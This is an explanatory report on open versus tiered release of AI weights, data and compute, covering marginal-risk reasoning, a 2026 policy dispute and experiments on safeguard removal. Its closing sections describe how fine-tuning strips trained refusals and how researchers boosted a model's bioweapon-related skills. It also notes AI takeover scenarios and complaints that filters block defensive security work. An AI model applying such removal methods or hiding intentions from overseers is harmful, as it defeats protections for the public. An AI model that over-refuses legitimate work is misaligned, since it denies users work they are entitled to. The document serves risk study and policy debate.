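# Open release of AI datasets, compute and models, and the case for tiered access to dangerous capabilities

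## What can be opened and what tiered access means

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers learned in training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. After training, the developer decides who outside the company may use the model, who may alter it, and who may see how the company built it. Some developers publish the model for anyone to download, some keep it on their own machines and sell access over the internet, and some don't offer it outside the company. Open release gives everyone the same access, while tiered access gives different users different levels of access, with stricter checks for riskier data, models or functions. The choice matters most for models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, because open release lets criminals download the same files as university laboratories.

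### Data, code, weights and compute

Four things go into a working model, and a developer can share any one of them while withholding the rest.

The training data is the text, images or other material from which the model learns. Anyone who has it can look up what the model has seen, which helps answer questions that are hard to settle by testing the model from outside. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of tracing a model's bias to its sources and checking whether the questions in a benchmark (a standard test) were in the training set, in which case a high score means little. The Pile, a dataset used to train many language models, is small enough to share publicly, at 1,346 gigabytes. Developers who withhold their data more often do so because of intellectual property, consent or privacy than because of size.

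A model's code has at least two parts: training code, which prepares the data and runs the learning process, and inference code, which runs the finished model. A user with only the inference code can run the model but cannot repeat or vary the way its developer made it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *Beyond Release* (2025) that even published training code can be useless if it depends on software libraries that only the developer has.

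The weights are billions or trillions of numbers, and most of the dispute is about them. Anyone with a copy, inference code and a machine to run it on can run the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, but a person who downloads the weights pays none of this. They can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training.

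Compute is the processing power that trains, alters or runs a model. Unlike the other three, it can't be copied, because it comes from specialised chips that someone has to buy or rent. Solaiman and colleagues calculated the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights. In a compressed format, the weights fill 405 gigabytes and need at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 excluding servers. In the original format, they fill 810 gigabytes and need eleven, at about $300,000. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is larger still. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download as 1.56 terabytes, so the weights alone would fill twenty such processors. By contrast, a version of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer. Solaiman and colleagues therefore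 distinguish between what is available and what is accessible. A very large model on a public website is available to everyone, but accessible only to people who have a server room or can afford to rent one.

### Levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the usual framework for describing release options. It arranges systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 from fully closed to fully open. Later authors have added levels but kept the order.

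At the closed end, only the developer can use the model. When DeepMind announced its language model Gopher and Google announced its image generator Imagen, neither company gave outsiders access. Outsiders then know only what the developer chooses to show, and Solaiman warns that developers can cherry-pick these samples. For example, a developer could show pictures of animals and human silhouettes from a system whose pictures of people might have revealed a bias.

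At the next level of openness, the developer admits partners it has vetted. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from general release over cybersecurity concerns and offered through a programme called Project Glasswing. Solaiman calls this selection of users gating, and it can be combined with almost any way of delivering a model. It works best while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can then withdraw permission. A gated download is weaker because a partner can pass the file on, and the developer may never find out.

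A public service lets anyone who signs up use the model, either in an application such as a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), through which other software sends requests and receives answers. The developer keeps the weights and can log activity, limit the number of requests and close accounts. Writers on governance call this kind of controlled use structured access.

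Some services also offer hosted fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the altered model through the service. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as more expensive and restrictive than fine-tuning one's own model, since the customer can use only the methods the developer has built. Hosted fine-tuning also gives closed models a weakness of open ones, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals wherever the training runs.

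Zhang draws the critical boundary at downloadable weights, because users then have their own copy of the model and the developer can no longer update safety filters, revoke access, watch for patterns of abuse or switch the system off. A fully open release also includes the training data and code, though sources can disagree about which models qualify. Solaiman counted BLOOM, a language model that some 1,000 researchers built in public, as fully open, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it one step lower because its licence forbids certain uses.

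Solaiman also places staged release on the line, though it is better understood as movement along it, because the developer widens access step by step and watches for misuse between steps. The plan can fail if the weights get out early, as they did for the image generator Stable Diffusion, 12 days after its hosted release. In assessed release, a risk assessment determines how far along the line a model may go. Many large developers have written such rules for themselves in what they call frontier safety policies. Zhang describes these as nested if-then commitments, in which a model that crosses a lower threshold of dangerous ability might be released only to verified users, and one that crosses a high threshold might not be released to the public at all. A developer can also offer the same model at more than one level of access, with strict filters for the public and looser ones for verified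 researchers. Most proposals for tiered access are for this kind of arrangement.

### Open-weight and fully open models

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, has extended the term to AI. Version 1.0 of its AI definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms usable in practice, the developer must also publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. News reports often use "open source" more loosely, for any model that can be downloaded.

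Under that last requirement, developers must share the data that the law lets them share, say where others can find or buy what is public or for sale, and describe in detail whatever they cannot share, such as medical records. Some critics say this defeats the purpose, because nobody can reproduce the system exactly without the full data set. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* replies that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of fields like medicine. Both sides have a point, depending on the use. A good description of the data is enough for a hospital that wants to build a similar model from its own records, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether a particular document was in the training set.

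In this report, a fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. An open-weight model is any model whose weights the public can download, whatever else its developer shares. When volunteers tested existing models against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, OLMo from the research institute AI2 and Pythia from the non-profit group EleutherAI passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, though a few very popular models can shift these shares considerably.

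Kimi K3 shows how much a developer can publish without making a model fully open. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3开放日* lists the weights, a technical report and several pieces of the software that supported training. The company did not release the complete training data, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. K3's licence also requires any business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, which is hard to reconcile with use "for any purpose". Willison credits the company with saying "open weight" in its own materials, but Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes a launch statement that calls K3 an "open-source coding model".

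### What changes when the weights are public

Kapoor and 24 colleagues from universities, companies and civil society identified five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. Much of the later literature starts from their list because these properties produce both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models.

The first effect of releasing a model's weights is broader access. A developer may attach conditions to a download, such as a minimum age, but can hardly enforce them, so the weights are in effect public. Many people still lack the skill to use them or can't afford the hardware. The second effect is greater customisability. Holders of the weights can fine-tune the model, prune it (cut out parts that contribute little) or quantise it (store each number less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper machines). They can use the same methods to adapt it to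 a language that no company serves or to train away its refusals.

Third, people can adapt and run the model locally. A hospital or bank does not have to send confidential records to another company, and a laboratory can keep using one version for years. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, which makes earlier experiments impossible to repeat. Fourth, the developer cannot withdraw access. Fifth, the developer cannot monitor or moderate use, because by default it cannot see what people do with their copies.

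The last of these is less absolute than it sounds. A developer can't observe someone who runs the model on a private machine, but many users go through hosting companies, which know what models they serve and could cooperate in watching for abuse. This matters more for larger models. According to Willison, seven providers were selling access to K3 on a single marketplace soon after its weights appeared, and for most customers that is more realistic than buying the processors to run it. A well-funded group with bad intentions can still buy them, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the risk from the largest models to lie mainly with well-resourced actors.

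The inability to rescind access has no such partial remedy. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Their framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open models itself, so the point does not come only from opponents of openness. Moonshot AI first offered K3 as a hosted service and released it for download eleven days later. If a developer withdraws an open model, websites can take down their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who has already saved the file can keep it, run it and send it to others. The operator of a closed model can also correct a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open one can only publish a new version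 and hope that people adopt it. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

A developer that keeps a harmless model closed deprives people of its benefits for a time but can publish it later. Publishing a dangerous model cannot be undone, so the developer has to finish any testing it means to rely on before release. Closed access is also only partly reversible. Closing an account does not take back the answers the model has already given, and thieves can copy closed weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known theft that had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025.

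### The two dangerous capabilities

People misuse models in many ways, including scams, disinformation and fake sexual images of real people, but the case for restricting access rests mostly on cyberattacks and biological weapons, where one success could cause large-scale harm. Zhang found that, as of April 2026, nearly all published frontier safety policies set thresholds for both. The policies usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN.

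The dangerous capability in cyberattacks is finding a vulnerability (a flaw that lets an outsider make software do what its owner never intended) and then writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the most advanced closed models were beginning to do both by the time of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company repairing its software needs much the same skill as an intruder, at least until the point where the company writes a patch and the intruder breaks in.

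For biological weapons, the concern is a model that helps someone obtain, grow, alter or spread a disease-causing organism or a toxin. General facts about pathogens are already in textbooks, so evaluators worry more about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people normally pick up in a laboratory, and about troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment failed. Here too the ability has a legitimate use, because vaccine researchers need help with failed experiments. AI developers cannot easily remove the harmful ability without damaging the useful one, which is a large part of why attention has turned to who gets access.

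### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The question predates the current generation of models. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months of 2019. Solaiman's timeline shows that in the following years large companies increasingly kept their strongest systems closed, while smaller groups founded on openness published theirs. In October 2023, a White House executive order called for a report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and that August OpenAI released its first open-weight models since GPT-2. In July 2026, Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3. It was the largest open-weight language model available at its launch and, in the company's own tests, performed close to the best closed models.

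## Arguments in principle for and against open release

When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, the company and its critics both argued in terms taken from computer security. People who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public some weeks later, a practice security researchers call "responsible disclosure". They reason that criminals would probably find the flaw anyway, and that nobody can fix it without knowing about it. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in responsible disclosure. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and published it, to show that a malicious group could easily do the same and that holding back the original was futile.

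In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether the norms for disclosing software vulnerabilities suit AI research. They concluded that AI researchers could not assume so, and most of their reasons apply to open-weight models today.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

An attacker gains little from a publication if he could have found out the same thing himself or lacks the skill to use it. Those in between gain the most, and Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". Where the zone lies depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific idea helps people who could nearly have come up with it themselves, while code helps the less skilled. Weights help those who cannot pay for the training, which for a leading model now means almost everyone, including competent criminal groups.

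Whether defenders gain from publication depends mostly on whether a remedy exists and how easily it can be distributed. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws in mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Some viruses may have no remedy at all, and HIV still has no vaccine. The design of a uranium centrifuge is an extreme case, because it helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours protect themselves from one.

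Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse would be harder to defend against than software flaws, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In the fraud they give as an example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can change. A program that detects artificial voices might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls, and attackers could train their own systems to evade it. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not consider benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth, so a developer could agree that publishing a particular model would harm security and still have good reason to publish it.

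Their paper predates language models that can find software flaws or help with failed experiments. Owners can patch software much faster than anyone can develop, make and deliver a vaccine. On this reasoning, open release is easier to defend for a model good at hacking than for one equally good at virology. But the optimistic view of software comes from cases in which one researcher reports one flaw and gives the maker time to respond. People using a model that anyone can download may find many flaws at once, and they need not warn anybody. The harm would then depend largely on how quickly hospitals, small firms and the owners of old industrial equipment install patches, as well as how quickly programmers write them.

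### Marginal risk

People who agree that a model helps attackers can still disagree about releasing it, because attackers also have search engines, textbooks and other models. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed counting only the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what attackers could already do with those resources. They set out six steps for assessing this risk and applied them to two kinds of misuse.

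| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people made without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one bot made over 100,000 images |
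| 3. Existing defences | Layers of protection, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Online platforms can take images down |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model | Documented cases; fine-tuned models make images of a chosen person easily |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | The models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible |
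| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools, and the balance does not shift dramatically | Models already released stay open to misuse whatever later ones can do |

They judged the marginal risk low for the software flaws and considerable for the images. In both cases the weights are public and nobody can recall them, so the difference comes from the kind of misuse. A single verdict on openness would therefore be wrong about one of the two.

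Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. For instance, one warned that open language models could give people access to pandemic pathogens, but did not describe the existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues add that a study with such a gap may still be right, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase the risk. They acknowledge that their own method does not weigh the benefits of release against the harm and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

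The low figure for software flaws needs more caution now than when it was published in February 2024. It depends on the assumption in the last row that better models would not upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have since become much better at finding and exploiting flaws.

Choosing what to compare a new model with is harder. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers widely use marginal risk but apply it inconsistently, without a shared baseline, and that companies compare their models with competitors' models. If each company compares its new model with a competitor's latest one, every release can appear to add little risk while the total risk keeps growing. Tse and colleagues point out that a comparison on the day of release can also miss later harm, because users may fine-tune the model afterwards. They found that most evaluations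 make no systematic comparison with existing tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows what the two sides would have to agree on:

added harm = attempts per year × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × damage per success × years until an equivalent model is available anyway

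Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack and each success causes $500 million of damage. If 1% succeed without the model and 3% succeed with it, the model adds 20 × 0.02 × $500 million, or $200 million, of expected damage a year. The total added damage depends on how long the world would otherwise have gone without such a model.

| Time until an equivalent model is available anyway | Added harm |
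|---|---|
| Two weeks | about $8 million |
| Six months | $100 million |
| Three years | $600 million |
| Ten years | $2 billion |

A developer who expects a competitor to publish something similar in two weeks will estimate that release does little harm, which the benefits could easily outweigh. A critic who expects nothing similar for three years will estimate about 75 times as much harm, even if the two agree on every other number.

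They may also be asking different questions. Suppose five developers all have such a model ready. If any one of them holds back, another will publish within two weeks, so each estimates that holding back would prevent $8 million of harm. If all five held back and the next developer was three years behind, they would prevent $600 million of harm, far more than the $40 million their separate estimates add up to. This is why Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard the argument that someone else will publish anyway, and to ask what they would want the whole field to do. The advice suits a government or an industry agreement better than a single company, because a company that holds back alone gives up the benefits of release and may prevent very little harm.

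A closed model of the same ability is "equivalent" for an attacker only if the attacker can get around its safeguards. Someone who trusts those safeguards will therefore assign a larger value to the last term than someone who expects them to fail. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe.

The formula comes from theory, but its numbers have to be estimated from evidence. Estimates of attempts have to come from records of crime and terrorism, which omit undiscovered plots. Estimating the difference in success rates requires trials that compare people working with and without the model. Past attacks give some idea of the damage, but they are a poor guide to a catastrophe that has never happened. Estimating the waiting time requires measuring how quickly other developers catch up. The formula is also too simple in places. It treats the number of attempts as fixed,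 although a helpful model may lead more people to try, and it omits any benefit defenders get from the same model.

### Racing and the concentration of power

Open release also affects competition between developers. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers this for AI systems far more powerful than those of its day. In the near term, Bostrom favoured almost any increase in openness, since sharing code and ideas spreads useful technology at little cost. He worried about the last stage before someone builds an AI that generally surpasses people. If all developers have the same algorithms, the leaders will be close together, and any that slows down risks being overtaken. Bostrom imagines a safety method that needs six months of work after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and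 still be first, but one only a month ahead would be overtaken by a less careful rival if it did.

Bostrom thought openness would make it less likely that a small group kept the benefits of advanced AI to itself. Elon Musk had given this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that nobody can dominate if everyone has the technology. Bostrom objected that some technologies may favour attack so strongly that spreading them is dangerous. If engineering a destructive microbe became cheap while protection stayed very expensive, each additional group able to make one would raise the chance that somebody released one. He judged that the political effects of openness are negative on balance for anyone whose main aim is to avoid human extinction or a comparable disaster.

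However, he judged different kinds of openness separately. He thought that sharing safety techniques was clearly good and that openness about a developer's goals was generally welcome. He also saw that a developer could publish its early work and stop publishing later, though its openness would then no longer be a credible promise to share the final result.

Bostrom was writing about source code and scientific ideas, and his argument is weaker for weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that he and other early critics of OpenAI's plan to be open expected AI to consist of algorithms that could simply leak. He writes that people who download weights can use a model but not improve on it. That is a little too strong, since they can fine-tune it, but they cannot make the next generation without a great deal of compute. Publishing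 weights therefore narrows a leader's advantage less than publishing the whole training method would. It also spreads power less, because people who download a model depend on its developer to publish the next one. Kapoor and colleagues likewise doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration among makers of chips and other hardware.

Open weights give more people control over how a model behaves. The developer of a closed model decides which requests it refuses for all users, while anyone who holds a model's weights can change what it refuses. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, argues that open models also make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information. It considers restrictions a greater risk at present than the models themselves. This is a strong argument for openly releasing models without dangerous capabilities,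 but if a model could help build a weapon, anyone with the weights could also remove its refusals to do so.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Both sides restated their case in July 2026, when American officials were discussing limits on Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), at its launch. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft guided the letter's preparation and that 235 companies had signed by 2 August, including OpenAI, which had not signed at launch. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. Both sides had commercial interests. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips, and some people accused Anthropic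 of wanting a ban to protect its own business.

Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He asks instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He also asks for tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation, but these concern competition with authoritarian governments more than openness.

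The signatories concede that nobody can recall released weights. Their main answer is that defenders need models of comparable ability when attackers use advanced AI. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. The signatories are right about what defenders need, but a developer could meet that need by giving access only to vetted defenders. The better argument for open weights is that restricted access can fail the people it is meant to serve. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports complaints from security researchers that the filters on Anthropic's models block defensive work too. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had this problem with a commercial model while investigating a break-in that July and used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

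The letter also claims that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, which thieves could breach and whose faults outsiders might not detect. Amodei does not answer this directly, although his tests would cover closed models. The risk of theft makes closed models less safe than they look, but it doesn't make open ones safer, since an open release gives everyone what a thief would have to steal. The danger of relying on a few models is more serious. Kapoor and colleagues compare it to Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that caused huge security problems because so many computers used the same kinds of processor. They expect open models to bring more variety because users alter them. Bostrom feared the reverse, that developers who could copy one another's work would build similar systems with the same flaw. Several competing closed models would also provide some variety.

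The signatories also argue that when many people can examine a model, they will find its weaknesses and develop better safeguards, as happened with open-source software. Amodei denies that this necessarily follows. The comparison with software works for research into how models behave. Bostrom thought outsiders especially valuable in that research, because developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities. The comparison works less well for misuse, because someone using a model to plan an attack has no reason to install a better safeguard, whereas a business that runs a web server wants the latest security patch.

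The two sides are closer on concentration of power. The signatories say that open weights stop a few providers from controlling a critical technology, and Amodei agrees that they strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. The concentration he fears most is an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States. He considers openness irrelevant to that danger, since such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army.

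Amodei's strongest objection concerns biology, which the signatories do not mention. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compares such a defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. This matches what Shevlane and Dafoe said about viruses, but Amodei presents it as a worry that testing should confirm or dismiss. Testing can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how long a country would need to make and distribute a vaccine.

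Neither document specifies what should happen to an open model that fails a safety test. The signatories ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", without saying whether a bad test result would count. Amodei wants tests before release but doesn't say what should happen if a developer cannot make a model safe enough. Alexander finds the statement ambiguous on this point, since he says the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If developers could not publish the weights of a model that failed, Amodei's proposal would ban some open models but keep open models in general legal.

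### Waiting for limited harm

Alexander expects open release of powerful models to prove unsustainable, but he doesn't want opponents to use their political influence trying to stop it now. He thinks governments resist paying for protection against a danger until it has happened, and then react strongly, even excessively. He therefore thinks campaigners should demand early action only where the first serious harm would come too late to serve as a warning. He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't include hacking, because he expects a wave of attacks to cost billions of dollars and provoke a ban long before hacking destroyed the internet.

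Alexander extends the argument to biological weapons with less confidence. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that even a second death from an AI-assisted anthrax letter would cause enough alarm to bring in controls. The strongest counterargument, which he raises himself, is that attempts are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no small attack before a large one becomes possible. He thinks it more likely that AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

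Suppose, as an invented example, that capable groups attempt a biological attack once every five years on average, at random times, and that models take two years to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of no attempt in those two years would be about two in three. If AI made attempts five times as frequent, the chance would fall to about one in seven. The argument for waiting therefore depends heavily on Alexander's guess that attempts will increase. It also assumes that a late reaction would still work, although a ban on new releases could not recall the model that caused the first alarm.

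### An attempt to weigh deaths against benefits

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher concerned mainly with the loss of human control over AI, tried to quantify both sides of the argument in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He considered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. He estimated that about 100,000 more people a year would die, in expectation, if developers released such models with open weights than if only closed models with good safeguards had the same ability.

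The estimate depends mostly on a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt puts COVID-19 deaths at about 30 million and supposes that open models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives only 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest of the estimate has to come from a higher probability or from pandemics worse than COVID-19. He says that the worst outcomes account for much of the risk, and he calls the estimate quite uncertain because nobody knows how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. A reader of the post compared the figure with deaths from epidemics since 1900 and found that it would raise the expected toll by about 4%, but did not know whether that was too high or too low.

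At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, since the same model would still be sold as a closed service. He still thinks release would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use the weights to study how to keep AI under control and the public would learn sooner what AI can do. He estimates the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from AI at perhaps 20% of humanity.

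With a risk that large, even a tiny change could outweigh the deaths Greenblatt expects from open release. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so lowering the risk by one part in 16,000 would offset a year of those deaths. Raising it by the same amount would double them, and Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also raise the risk by helping outsiders make AI more powerful. Nobody has measured either effect. A reader who thinks a takeover very unlikely would reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate of deaths, and Greenblatt agrees that open release would probably not be worth those deaths if he expected people to handle the later risks well.

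He would not campaign for the release of such models, and he thinks people worried about losing control of AI should not campaign against it either. He expects to oppose open release once models can greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and keep running without human help. Until then, he wants developers to test for biological risks and remove virology data from training, and companies that make DNA to order to check their customers. He also says the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models.

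## Experiments on safeguards in released weights

Greenblatt's estimate compares open release with closed models whose safeguards work, and assumes that those safeguards would fail once anyone could download the weights. Researchers can test this by altering a model to stop it from refusing harmful requests and then measuring what it can do.

### Why trained refusals fail

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from trillions of words and word fragments. Developers later train it to decline dangerous requests. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that this later training restricts what the model says but leaves the underlying ability intact. Filters that block harmful answers also leave the ability intact, and anyone running a downloaded copy can omit them.

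Refusal training is also shallow, in that it acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes its own models, cites research showing this in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* and notes that researchers could discover it only because they had open weights to study.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well refusals survive alterations to 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion weights. It altered each model in nine ways and tried 40 settings for each. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attempt counted only if the altered model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. For every model, at least one alteration produced a harmfulness score above 0.74.

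Without the condition on general knowledge, some altered models complied with nearly every request but had lost so much ability that their answers might have been of little use. A study that reports only compliance rates can therefore exaggerate the danger.

Hossain and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed a model's refusals, and other work in which people accidentally weakened refusals while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose. Many users don't need to fine-tune a model themselves, because others publish copies with the refusals already removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so designers can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

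### The gpt-oss study

If people can remove a model's refusals once its weights are public, testing it with those refusals in place reveals little about the risk of releasing it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore trained the larger one for harmful tasks, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

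The researchers first rewarded the model for answering requests it had learned to refuse. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its score on a set of difficult science questions. They then tried to improve its biology skills with expert data and practice in searching the web, and its hacking skills with 264 puzzles from security competitions.

The released model's refusals had concealed its ability on one biology test, a set of open questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20%. The model scored about zero because it refused to answer, but after the harmful training it scored higher than the experts.

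OpenAI compared the altered model with three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|---|
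| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

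Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. The model improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed behind o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, which had little to do with security.

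Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but would not substantially advance what open models could do. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. If they had, those models would probably have scored higher and gpt-oss would have added less.

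However, attackers can use a different model for each step of their work, so the risk from a new model depends on whether it is the best at any important step. gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the open rivals at troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols, which is close to the practical know-how that evaluators worry about most. Even the unaltered version was ahead. This lead is easy to overlook when the model is described as about as capable as others overall.

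The study may also have underestimated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, which a determined attacker might do.

### Tests of Inkling and GLM-5.2

In 2026 Thinking Machines ran similar tests on its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company reported that these versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, and one, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in the same fields.

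The company's statement gives no scores, so readers cannot tell whether "comparable" means slightly behind the other models or slightly ahead. The training it describes only taught the models to comply, whereas OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss better at the dangerous tasks. The results are therefore good evidence of what someone could do by removing the refusals, but weaker evidence of what someone could do by spending a million dollars on further training.

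The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested the model's refusals with tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which cites a report by TechCrunch. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking tests on it.

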